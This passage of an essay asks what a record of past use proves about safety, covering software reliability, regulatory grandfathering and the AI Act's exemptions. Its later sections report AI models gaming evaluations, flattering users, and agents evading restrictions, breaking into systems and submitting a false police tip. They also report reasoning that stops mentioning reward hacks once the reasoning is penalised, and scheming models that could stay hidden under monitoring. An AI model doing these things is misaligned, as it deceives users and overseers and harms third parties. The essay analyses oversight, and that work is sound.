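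Past service counts only if someone detects every failure, including those that another safeguard hides. The Therac-20's record did not meet this condition, because it contained many failures that nobody had traced to the software. AECL also changed the product when it built the Therac-25, replacing the Therac-20's independent circuits with software. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors, partly because it assumed that use in the field had reduced them.

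A different fault caused the last overdose, in January 1987. The software used a one-byte counter to decide whether to check the turntable's position. At every 256th step, the counter returned to zero and the software skipped the check. By chance, the operator pressed a button at exactly that moment.

### The dispute over clean hours

Suppliers do rely on long records of use. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (2013), Andy Loebl describes a case he reviewed for the American nuclear regulator between 2008 and 2010. An American company and its partner argued that their software was suitable for new reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. To judge this claim, the regulator would need to know what the software had been doing during that time and who would have noticed a failure.

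Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who co-wrote the best-known investigation of the Therac-25, doubts that such claims can work at all. In the thread Ladkin started, Leveson (2013) argued that a program may run millions of times while some of its instructions run once or never. Code for handling rare errors, for example, seldom runs but often matters most when something goes wrong. Leveson knew of many counterexamples, including Ariane 5, but of no empirical evaluation showing that the statistical method works.

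Ladkin replied that the mathematics is well established but its assumptions make it impractical for most real software. He argued that Ariane 5 could not refute the method, because the method requires the new inputs to match the old ones, and Ariane 5's inputs had nothing in common with Ariane 4's. Leveson answered that only one value in perhaps thousands fell outside the old range.

Both descriptions can be right, depending on what counts as an input. If a whole flight is one input, the two rockets had none in common, because no Ariane 5 flight matched any Ariane 4 flight. But if each measurement is an input, nearly all of Ariane 5's may have looked like Ariane 4's. An engineer who compared the rockets measurement by measurement might reasonably have called the conditions "clearly comparable", which is what the 61508 Association requires.

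Even code that runs regularly can fail when it receives a new value. The alignment routine that failed on Ariane 5 had run on every Ariane 4 flight. Leveson suggested that it had run perhaps once on Ariane 4, but it was the late hold the routine was meant for that had happened only once.

The objection about rarely used code is sound, but it doesn't always defeat the method. Suppose a program has handled a million requests and run its emergency routine once. The record gives almost no information about that routine. The estimate for the whole program still holds if future requests come in the same mix, because the routine will seldom run, but it fails if the next customer has more emergencies. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether anyone can show that the mix will stay the same. Bishop (2013), a software reliability statistician writing in the same thread, accepted that varying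 inputs make failures random but called it "pretty tricky" to show that two environments are the same.

A further difficulty is that software with rare faults can easily run for years without failing. Ladkin (2005) estimated that even the best statistical testing finds only faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours. In the 1980s, Edward Adams, a researcher at IBM, found that about a third of the faults in the company's software were so rare that a single copy would run for thousands of years before one of them caused a failure. Each such fault poses little risk to a single user, but a program with many copies or many such faults can still fail fairly often.

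Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on careful development and mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. They point out that in nearly 30 years, no airliner had been lost in passenger service because software built to DO-178B failed to implement its requirements. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) note that this is itself a loose statistical argument from past use. Nobody has shown how much of the good record is due to the standard.

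A service record also depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the software met its requirements, but those requirements let it push the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Daniels and Tudor recognise this problem and call requirements the weak link. But a perfect record of meeting requirements can still include fatal crashes, and a mathematical proof that the code met its requirements would not have prevented these two.

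### Where regulators accepted the statistics

British nuclear regulators have accepted statistical evidence for software. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) says that British rules require statistical evaluation of the emergency systems that shut down reactors. The main protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station uses software and had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini report that testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence.

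Several things made this possible. The target was modest because the station also has a hard-wired backup. A protection system has a narrow job and can reset after each demand. Demands are far apart, so one is unlikely to affect the next. Testers who create the demands themselves know the right response and can recognise a wrong one.

Most of these conditions would also hold for real emergencies, but those are far too rare. Demonstrating the Sizewell target at 99% confidence takes 4,600 demands without a failure, or 4,600 years for a reactor that needs one emergency shutdown a year. Ordinary service therefore could not have replaced the deliberate tests behind the best-known success of the statistical method.

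### The old sensor and the new one

Strict rules can also make a product less safe. Ladkin's 2022 paper describes a colleague whose company makes sensors for chemical plants. The sensors' software hasn't caused a failure in decades, but the company wrote it before IEC 61508 existed. As Ladkin reads the standard, the company would have to rewrite the software before selling the sensors for new safety uses, and the rewrite might introduce new faults.

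In a 2016 talk, Ladkin asked the audience to imagine riding in a mine lift. In one version, the safety software has worked for fifteen years. In the other, engineers have replaced equally reliable software because its paperwork was incomplete, and the new program, which is perfectly documented, is making its first trip.

Most people would choose the old software, and for the same lift in the same mine they would probably be right. The choice is less clear if the old software comes from a mine with a shorter shaft, or if a mechanical brake previously caught its mistakes. The sensor company can also keep the old program, document what it does, and test it with the inputs the new plant will produce, including the rare ones. Doing so costs money but avoids discarding a working program.

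## Why do lawmakers exempt what is already in use, if not because it is proven safe?

The sensor company would have to pay for a rewrite that might make its product worse. Lawmakers face a similar problem on a larger scale, because a new safety rule usually costs much more to apply to existing things than to things not yet built. Most exemptions for old technology exist mainly because of this difference in cost, and partly because of politics.

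### Guarding against the new

Peter Huber wrote in 1983 that American law sets standards for old risks and screens new ones. Under this system, the regulator must justify a standard for an old risk, while the maker must show that a new risk is acceptable. Huber argued that this division gives old products other advantages besides the favourable burden of proof.

Screening also makes the company pay for the evidence. If tests on a pesticide cost $20 million and the maker expects to earn $19 million from it, the maker won't submit it for approval, even if it is completely safe. Delay reduces sales of a new product, but it saves money for the owner of an old one, who can carry on until the agency finishes its rule. Laws on old risks also tend to limit what a rule may cost. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a limit on cotton dust that the workplace safety agency estimated would leave 15% of textile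 workers with byssinosis, a lung disease. A stricter limit would have cost the industry too much.

Huber thought Congress treats old and new risks differently mainly because it believes keeping out a new risk is cheaper than cleaning up an old one. Cleaning up takes money, and the owners, workers and customers who would pay know who they are and complain. Keeping a product out seems free, because the people it would have helped usually never hear of it. But patients who wait years for a drug already on sale abroad are harmed by the delay.

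Huber's main objection was that most new products replace old ones, so blocking a new product can leave people with something worse. The FDA once banned bottles made of a plastic called acrylonitrile because traces of a carcinogen leached into the drink. The alternative was glass, and exploding glass bottles had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year before plastic ones arrived. The law did not let the agency compare the two. It also could not approve the sweetener aspartame on the grounds that it was safer than saccharin, which Congress had kept legal by a special act. Huber wanted a single regulator to compare all the products that serve the same purpose.

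This is a good objection to judging new products in isolation, but Huber went further and called new technologies "almost uniformly safer" than the ones they replace. The welded steel frames in Los Angeles and the intravenous vitamin E that killed premature babies were both newer than their alternatives. A comparison also needs data on the old product, and a regulator comparing phenylpropanolamine with a newer decongestant in 1990 would have had very little. Huber's proposal would therefore mean more testing of old products as well as easier entry for new ones.

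### The old filter

The cost of changing old things is real, though Congress may exaggerate it. In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, Shavell (2008) worked out when this cost justifies an exemption. Suppose a factory bought a smoke filter for $100,000 that prevents $120,000 of harm over the coming years. Then a better filter becomes available that costs $90,000 and prevents $160,000 of harm.

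| | Cost from now on | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New factory buys the old type | $100,000 | $120,000 | $20,000 |
| New factory buys the new type | $90,000 | $160,000 | $70,000 |
| Existing factory keeps its filter | $0 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Existing factory replaces it | $90,000 | $160,000 | $70,000 |

A new factory should buy the new filter, which is cheaper and better. The existing factory has already paid for a filter that prevents most of the harm, so replacing it would cost $90,000 and prevent only $40,000 more. Society is $50,000 better off if the law requires the new factory to meet the new standard and exempts the existing one.

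The exemption should end if the harm turns out to be large enough. In one of Shavell's examples, an old safety device leaves a 7% chance of a $700,000 accident, and a new one costing $20,000 would cut the chance to 5%. Replacing the device would save an average of $14,000 (2% of $700,000), so it isn't worthwhile. If the accident would instead do $900,000 of damage, the best new device costs $22,000 and cuts the chance to 4%. Replacing the old device would then save an average of $27,000 (3% of $900,000), so the firm should do it.

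A firm that replaces old equipment no longer has to maintain it, which weakens the case for an exemption. But replacement can also disrupt production, which strengthens the case. If fitting the $22,000 device also means shutting the factory at a cost of $8,000, the total is $30,000, more than the $27,000 benefit. If the factory is closing for renovation anyway and the extra cost falls to $1,000, the replacement is worthwhile again. This helps explain why building codes don't require upgrades until an owner renovates, though that rule also discourages renovation. Shavell imagines a factory that goes without a useful staff cafeteria because building one would end its exemption.

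The argument applies only to lasting precautions. A firm that inspects its tanks for leaks once a month has to pay for next month's inspection whatever it did last month. If weekly inspections are better, both old and new firms should adopt them. The argument is also weaker if there was no earlier rule and the existing factory has no filter. A new filter would then prevent the full $160,000 of harm, so an exemption could be justified only if fitting the filter to an old building were unusually expensive.

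Shavell's model assumes that everyone learns how harmful the activity is before deciding whether to change the rule, perhaps because an accident reveals it. He adds in a footnote that incomplete learning would not change the nature of his conclusions. That seems right if a regulator can only keep or replace the old device, since it can work with its best estimate. But the regulator can also test the old device.

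Suppose there is a 20% chance that the old filter stopped working years ago and nobody noticed. Replacing it would then prevent $160,000 of harm instead of $40,000. On average a replacement prevents

0.8 × $40,000 + 0.2 × $160,000 = $64,000

which is still less than its $90,000 cost, so ordering every factory to replace its filter would be a mistake. But a test would identify the filters that have failed, and replacing one of those gains $70,000. With a 20% chance of finding a failure, a reliable test is worth up to $14,000 per factory. The cost of replacement can therefore justify exempting old equipment from an upgrade without justifying an exemption from examination. Many of the technologies in earlier sections escaped both.

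### Reliance, staff, supply and power

People who followed the rules when they built or bought something, like the landlords in Los Angeles, feel cheated if the rules change, and courts take this seriously as a matter of fairness. Shavell accepts that this concern is a reason to keep the law stable where people have made lasting investments, but he rejects the claim that justified changes would discourage useful activities. A developer who expects to pay for future safety improvements has a reason to build something easier to improve.

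Regulators also have too few people to check everything at once. When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, about 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not have tested them all before letting sales continue. The law let them stay on the market unless the agency acted. Over the next four decades, the EPA required testing of only a few hundred and restricted a handful. In 1991 a court threw out most of its asbestos ban because the agency had not justified it well enough. In 2016 Congress told the EPA to work through the existing chemicals in order of priority. A staff shortage is a good reason to review chemicals in stages, but it doesn't justify exempting any of them from review.

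An abrupt rule can also take away something people need. The FDA tolerated unapproved thyroid medicine partly to avoid shortages, and the price of colchicine rose steeply after the agency took unapproved tablets off the market. If an essential product has no substitute, even a fairly dangerous version may be better than none.

Some exemptions mainly reflect who had influence when the law was written. Huber cites the economist Robert Crandall, who traced the lenient treatment of old pollution sources to competition between American regions. The industrial north had more political power and old factories, while the south and west were building new ones. Strict rules for new plants protected northern factories from southern competitors, regardless of the effect on air quality.

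### Old power plants and the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 set national emission limits for new power plants and left most existing ones to the states, which were usually more lenient. From 1977, an owner also needed a federal permit to build a large plant or to modify an old one in a way that significantly raised its emissions, but not for routine maintenance. Many lawmakers expected the old plants to wear out and close within a few decades, gradually ending the exemption.

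But the exemption gave owners a reason to keep repairing old plants rather than build new ones, which pollution controls made more expensive. In 1993 the economists Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue published a study of 44 American electricity companies between 1969 and 1983. They estimated that the stricter treatment of new plants had raised the average age of the companies' equipment by about three years. They found no statistically significant effect of this ageing on total emissions, but many of the exempt plants were still fairly young in 1983, when the data end.

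The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared fossil-fuel generating units that had started running by 1978 with newer ones. In 2010 the older units produced 45% of the two groups' electricity but 75% of their sulphur dioxide and 64% of their nitrogen oxides. For the same amount of electricity, they emitted about 3.6 times as much sulphur dioxide as the newer ones. The exemption can't account for all of this difference, since the older units burned mostly coal and many newer ones burned gas. But the older units were also less likely to have pollution controls, which the exemption allowed them to run without.

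In 1999 the federal government began suing owners of old plants, alleging that they had rebuilt the plants and called it maintenance. James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram later found that the coal plants most exposed to this enforcement cut their capital spending, with no clear improvement in emissions. As with Shavell's factory without a cafeteria, if an exemption ends only when the owner invests, stricter enforcement can lead the owner to invest less in an old plant instead of making it cleaner. Shavell considers the power-plant exemption a poor one, mainly because it lasts so long and allows so much rebuilding.

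Congress reduced old power plants' advantage in 1990 by capping sulphur dioxide from old and new plants together and making owners hold a tradable permit for every ton they emitted. An owner could fit a scrubber, switch to cleaner coal, buy permits or close the plant. Shavell's theory supports this approach, because an owner who pays for the harm has a reason to weigh it against the cost of an upgrade. The regulator also doesn't need to decide which plants to exempt. Between 1990 and 2010, power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by about two thirds, although cheaper low-sulphur coal and later rules also contributed.

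### Exemptions that expire

A simpler remedy is to give the exemption an end date. Under a 2001 European directive on large combustion plants, an owner could avoid new emission limits by agreeing to run the plant for no more than 20,000 hours from the start of 2008 and to close it by the end of 2015. Over those eight years, the plant could run less than 30% of the time. Kingsnorth, a large coal-fired power station in Kent, closed in December 2012, three years before the deadline.

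This exemption, which limits operating hours, lets owners get some further use out of equipment they have paid for and gives grid operators time to replace the supply. Nobody gains by repairing an old plant indefinitely. The limit on hours also caps the remaining exposure, which an end date alone wouldn't do.

An end date for an exemption works only if owners expect it to hold. Those who expect an extension may spend their money on lobbying instead of preparing to comply, and lawmakers do grant extensions, as Florida did after the Surfside condominium collapse.

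### One unit before the deadline

Europe's AI Act contains both kinds of exemption, and the permanent one covers many of the systems that the Act treats as most dangerous. Article 111 determines what happens to AI that is already on the market when the rules start to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, rewrote part of the article and moved the dates. As amended, the article works as follows.

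| Type of AI | On the market before | Must comply by |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, in fields such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | No date, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk, in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | No date, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk, intended for public authorities | The same dates | 2 August 2030 |
| Parts of the EU's large border and police databases | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
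| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video (duty to mark the output) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

For a private company's high-risk system, the exemption has no end date. Recital 39, part of the law's explanatory introduction, extends it to every later unit of the same type and model, so one lawful sale before the deadline exempts them all. The Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring, apply to old systems too.

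General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, get no such permanent exemption. Providers of models released before August 2025 have two years to comply with the duties for that category. The exemption from marking AI-generated content was shorter. The Commission proposed six months, until February 2027 (Van Eecke and Eastwood, 2025, *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies*), and Parliament wanted three. The final period was four months, ending on 2 December 2026, which Cuatrecasas describes as a last-minute compromise.

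The rule for public authorities shows that lawmakers could have set an end date for everyone's exemption. If a public employment office and a private recruiter use systems that rank job applicants in the same way, the office's system must comply by August 2030, but the recruiter's may never have to. *Recital 177* of the original Act justifies the stricter treatment by "public accountability" and doesn't suggest that private systems have a better safety record.

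### What counts as a change

A system loses the exemption if its design changes "significantly". Recital 177 equates this with "substantial modification", a term used elsewhere in the Act. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a system counts as new if its intended purpose changes, or if a change such as a new operating system or software architecture may affect its compliance. Fixing an on-screen typo would presumably not end the exemption, but turning a tool that schedules interviews into one that ranks candidates would.

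Retraining is harder to classify. A provider might train a hiring tool on newer applications every year without changing the rest of the software. Under the Act, whether a change is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the provider planned it in the initial conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before sale. An exempt system may never have had this assessment, so there may be no plan to compare the change with.

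Recital 39 is inconsistent about what ends the exemption. In one sentence the exemption lasts while the design "remains unchanged", and in another only a significant change ends it. The article itself uses the significant-change test, which applies because a recital can't override an article. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that AI systems change frequently and that in June the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification.

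If the guidelines count most updates as significant, few exemptions will last long, because providers update most commercial software. But some providers would then postpone useful changes, as the owners of old coal plants did. A provider that discovers its hiring tool is unfair to older applicants might hesitate to retrain it if doing so would make the tool subject to the whole Act. If the guidelines count few updates as significant, a system could change gradually into something quite different and remain exempt. Letting providers correct safety and fairness problems without losing the exemption would reduce the incentive to postpone repairs, although someone would have to check that the corrections were real.

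### A loophole?

Critics expect many systems to remain exempt from the Act permanently. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate it, told Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, that a hiring system sold before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision "a loophole" and warned that the delay encourages companies to release their riskiest systems early, since those carry the most obligations. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, makes the same complaint.

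In Shavell's model, when firms can choose when to enter a market, some enter early to secure the exemption. He therefore concludes that lawmakers should grant exemptions less often than his basic model implies. This incentive may be modest for AI, because a provider that rushes out a product must then avoid changing it significantly to keep the exemption, and business customers may demand compliance anyway. Any rush would probably come in 2027, shortly before the deadline.

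The objection predates the delay. In 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, European data protection authorities opposed exempting systems already on the market, and they recalled that position in January 2026, according to *EDPB, EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith.

Lawmakers exempt systems already in use mostly to allow time and limit disruption. Recital 177 mentions legal certainty, a period for companies to adapt, and continuity for people who already use the systems. The 2026 amendments add that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Without standards, a company would have had to guess what compliance required. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed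 deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management.

EDRi replies that lawmakers should have provided guidance and resources instead of reopening the Act, and blames industry pressure for much of the outcome. Soares cites a count by two campaign groups that found 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. The count does not establish which changes resulted from that access.

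Missing standards are a good reason to postpone the duties, but they don't explain why a system first sold in November 2027 should still be exempt in 2035, when the standards will presumably have existed for years. Continuity is a good reason to let a hospital or bank keep a system it depends on, but that reason doesn't apply to a customer who buys the system for the first time in 2030.

The economic argument is also weak for new sales. Redesigning software that a provider has already invested in could be expensive, but the provider pays for the redesign once, while the harm grows with the number of users. Suppose compliance would cost the provider of a hiring tool €400,000 and prevent €10,000 of harm at each employer that uses it. With ten employers, compliance would prevent only €100,000 of harm, so an exemption makes sense. With 200, it would prevent €2 million. Recital 39 lets the provider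 grow from ten customers to 200 without losing its exemption.

Many of the Act's duties, such as human oversight and keeping logs, are also continuing ones, more like inspecting a tank every week than buying a filter. They take some investment to set up, but starting them is not much more expensive for a system that has run for years without them than for a new one.

### A date and no record

To use the exemption, a provider needs to show when it first lawfully sold the product in the EU and that the design has not changed significantly since. It doesn't need to report how many people have used the product, in what conditions, or how often it went wrong. An untested hiring tool first sold to a single European customer on 1 December 2027 is therefore exempt, while a rival first sold in Europe two days later is not, even if it has ten years of carefully documented use in Canada.

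Other laws still apply to exempt systems, including those on data protection and discrimination. A new EU directive makes software companies liable, without proof of negligence, for defective products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under Shavell's theory, this kind of liability is preferable because it gives companies the same incentive to improve old products as new ones. But the directive covers losses such as injury and property damage, so it wouldn't help someone unfairly rejected by a hiring tool.

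The exemption may also prevent a safety record from developing. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor the systems' performance after sale and to report serious incidents. Read literally, Article 111 exempts old systems from these duties too. An employer could buy an exempt hiring tool in 2037, ten years after it was first sold, even though the Act had never required its provider to find out how it treats applicants.

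## What does deployment history show about an advanced AI model, and what does it miss?

A company that runs a large chatbot can keep the text of every conversation, because they all pass through its servers. Few technologies have left such a full record of what they did. The maker of an exempt hiring tool, by comparison, may never have to find out how the tool treats applicants. But even the chatbot company seldom learns whether someone took the chatbot's advice or how that turned out.

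Exposure also builds up very fast. In April 2025 OpenAI said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to a copy of its statement on Longterm Wiki. If each of them had one conversation a week, they would have three billion conversations in six weeks. If a certain kind of failure never occurred in those conversations, and somebody would have noticed if it had, the 3/T bound puts its rate below one in a billion conversations. A fleet of 1,000 airliners would have to fly for a thousand years to support the same bound per flight hour.

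### What users supply that testers can't

People bring a chatbot legal letters, half-finished spreadsheets, family quarrels and questions that mix two languages. Testers can't anticipate every such use, just as a clinical trial can't include every combination of patient and medicine.

Evidence from real use has another advantage over tests if a model can tell when it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answers. The benchmark measures how well models find obscure information on the web, so a score obtained that way is weak evidence of search ability. In a safety test, a model that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would. In experiments on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model's beliefs about oversight and about its grader's ability influenced whether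 it gamed a task.

Older products have occasionally done this too. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. In 2014 researchers from West Virginia University measured the exhaust of cars on the road, and one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Such cars had been on American roads for about five years by then. Drivers can't see nitrogen oxides, so ordinary driving did not expose the trick until someone measured the exhaust.

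### A flattering update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* includes an exchange from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

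According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies as an extra reward signal in training. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

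OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured flattery. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update.

The problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

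Real use had therefore revealed within three days what the tests before release had missed. But the trial with a small number of users was also real use, and its results wrongly favored the update. It measured approval, preferences and how much people used the product, and flattery can do well on all of these. Patients taking useless angina pills had been satisfied too. People noticed the update's effects because the change was large and sudden, so they could compare the new replies with last week's. If the model had become slightly more flattering each month for two years, the change would have been much harder to notice.

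### The best-measured record

Driverless cars are also learned systems, and their failures are much easier to count. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles of driving it would take to demonstrate that such cars are safe. The death rate on American roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than that would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

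Measuring the death rate takes far longer than putting a bound on it. With n deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√n of the estimate, so a 20% margin requires 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. Waymo's own researchers estimated that the cars had roughly 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and about 80% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The cars largely stayed off motorways and out of snow at that time. The record is still strong evidence, because serious crashes are hard to hide, federal rules require companies to report them, and human drivers have enough of them for a 90% difference to stand out.

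The record provided much weaker evidence about deaths. Two people had died in crashes that involved a Waymo car, one when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles and the other when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and was then struck by another car. If neither death counts as a failure by the Waymo, the upper limit is 3/T, or 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles. If both count, it is 6.3/T, or about 5. The American average is around 1.2, so the mileage alone could not exclude a death rate twice that of human drivers. The fall in serious injuries makes such a rate very unlikely, but only because deaths and serious injuries usually rise and fall together.

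The crash figures did not show that Waymo cars were illegally passing school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign out. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times, including at least five times after Waymo changed the software to prevent it. In December, the company recalled about 3,000 cars to correct the software again.

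None of those 19 passes injured a child, so none appears in the injury statistics. Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles by then, but this fault could show up only when they encountered stopped buses, which is a small part of all driving. The district detected the passes with cameras it had put on its buses to catch human drivers. A city without such cameras might have learned of the fault only from an accident.

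### Searching half a billion transcripts

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, can fail without leaving visible damage. Someone then has to find the failure in the transcript, the log of what the model wrote and did.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one such search in unusual detail. The company had run hacking exercises in which its Claude models were supposed to attack simulated targets. A configuration mistake left some exercises connected to the internet, and models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July 2026.

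That scan had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluation group, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

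An AI company that has kept its old transcripts can search them again whenever it learns of a new kind of failure. This wasn't possible with most older technologies. Upjohn, for example, couldn't go back and watch 750 million doses of Panalba take effect.

The search could still have missed incidents. The filter passed only about 2% of the transcripts to the second stage, where a Claude model checked them for misconduct by Claude models. The reviewing model may have the same blind spots as the models it reviewed, just as programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made mistakes in the same places. The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but a search that detects only 47% of such incidents would have a 5% chance of doing the same (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Unknown incidents may also be harder to detect than those people had already found.

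A month later the company disclosed less serious conduct. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

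Some cases involved American government websites. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around an obstacle instead of stopping.

Claude Haiku 4.5 used an online form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about the murder. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms. The model wrote that it remembered seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, but the page contained no description of a culprit, according to Bot Mutiny's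 *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. The tip had gone to spam and never reached a detective. For 72 days, Anthropic's transcripts and the website's tip records both contained the evidence, but nobody in either organisation recognised it. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

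All of this happened in the company's own tests and internal work, where its staff can read everything. Contracts and privacy rules often limit what the company may read when customers use the model. Complaints can reveal failures that annoy customers, but a customer whose agent quietly gets round another firm's paywall may be satisfied with the result and not report it.

Monitoring can produce a rate as well as a list of incidents. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that automated monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in under 0.01% of its responses and being clearly dishonest in under 0.0002%. The digest also lists no cases of overt malice or long-running deception. Over a billion responses, those rates would allow up to 100,000 circumventions and 2,000 clear lies. These figures include only what the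 monitoring detected, so if it caught one lie in ten, there could be up to 20,000 clear lies.

### Fewer visible faults, more hidden ones

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning for signs of misconduct. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an accidental experiment on how far developers can rely on it. The experiment concerns "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a sorting program might write one that just prints the answers the grader expects.

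In a small training run, Google's system for penalising such shortcuts had access to the model's written reasoning, so its penalties also put pressure on that reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

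If the 26% applies to the number of hacks, 1,000 of them at the start would have changed as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| **All hacks** | **1,000** | **1,260** |

A monitor that relied on the model's reasoning would have reported a 10% improvement while the model got 26% worse. A monitor that only searched for suspicious words would have reported a larger improvement.

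The run was not part of any model that Google released, so it doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon hides its shortcuts. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

A deployment record has the same weakness, since recorded failures can become rarer just because people detect fewer of them. If a developer repeatedly trains a model against the failures that users report, the model may learn to avoid failing or to fail in ways that users don't report. Google's researchers could tell the difference in their case because they examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. To find out whether failures have really become rarer, developers need a similar check that they have not used in training.

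### Good behaviour that depends on the stakes

An AI model acts on its understanding of its situation, unlike a weld, which breaks at a certain load whether or not an inspector is watching. The model could in principle behave well as long as misconduct would achieve little or would probably be caught, and behave differently once that changed. Researchers call it scheming when a model knowingly and deceptively pursues an aim its developer didn't intend.

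If a model is waiting for an opportunity to do harm, its clean record doesn't show how it will act when the stakes are high. The 3/T bound would still hold for low-stakes conversations, but T might be zero for high-stakes ones. Bayesian reasoning doesn't help much either. A harmless model and a perfectly patient one would both be certain to produce a clean record, so if an assessor starts with a 5% suspicion that the model is waiting, it should still be 5% after a billion clean conversations.

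That argument assumes a scheming model never mistakes an ordinary conversation for its opportunity to misbehave. A model that made this mistake once in 100 million conversations would make it about ten times in a billion. If monitors catch every mistake, a clean record over those billion conversations practically rules out such a model. If they catch one in ten, the model has a 37% chance of going undetected. A long clean record is therefore decent evidence against a careless schemer, but very poor evidence against one that rarely makes this mistake.

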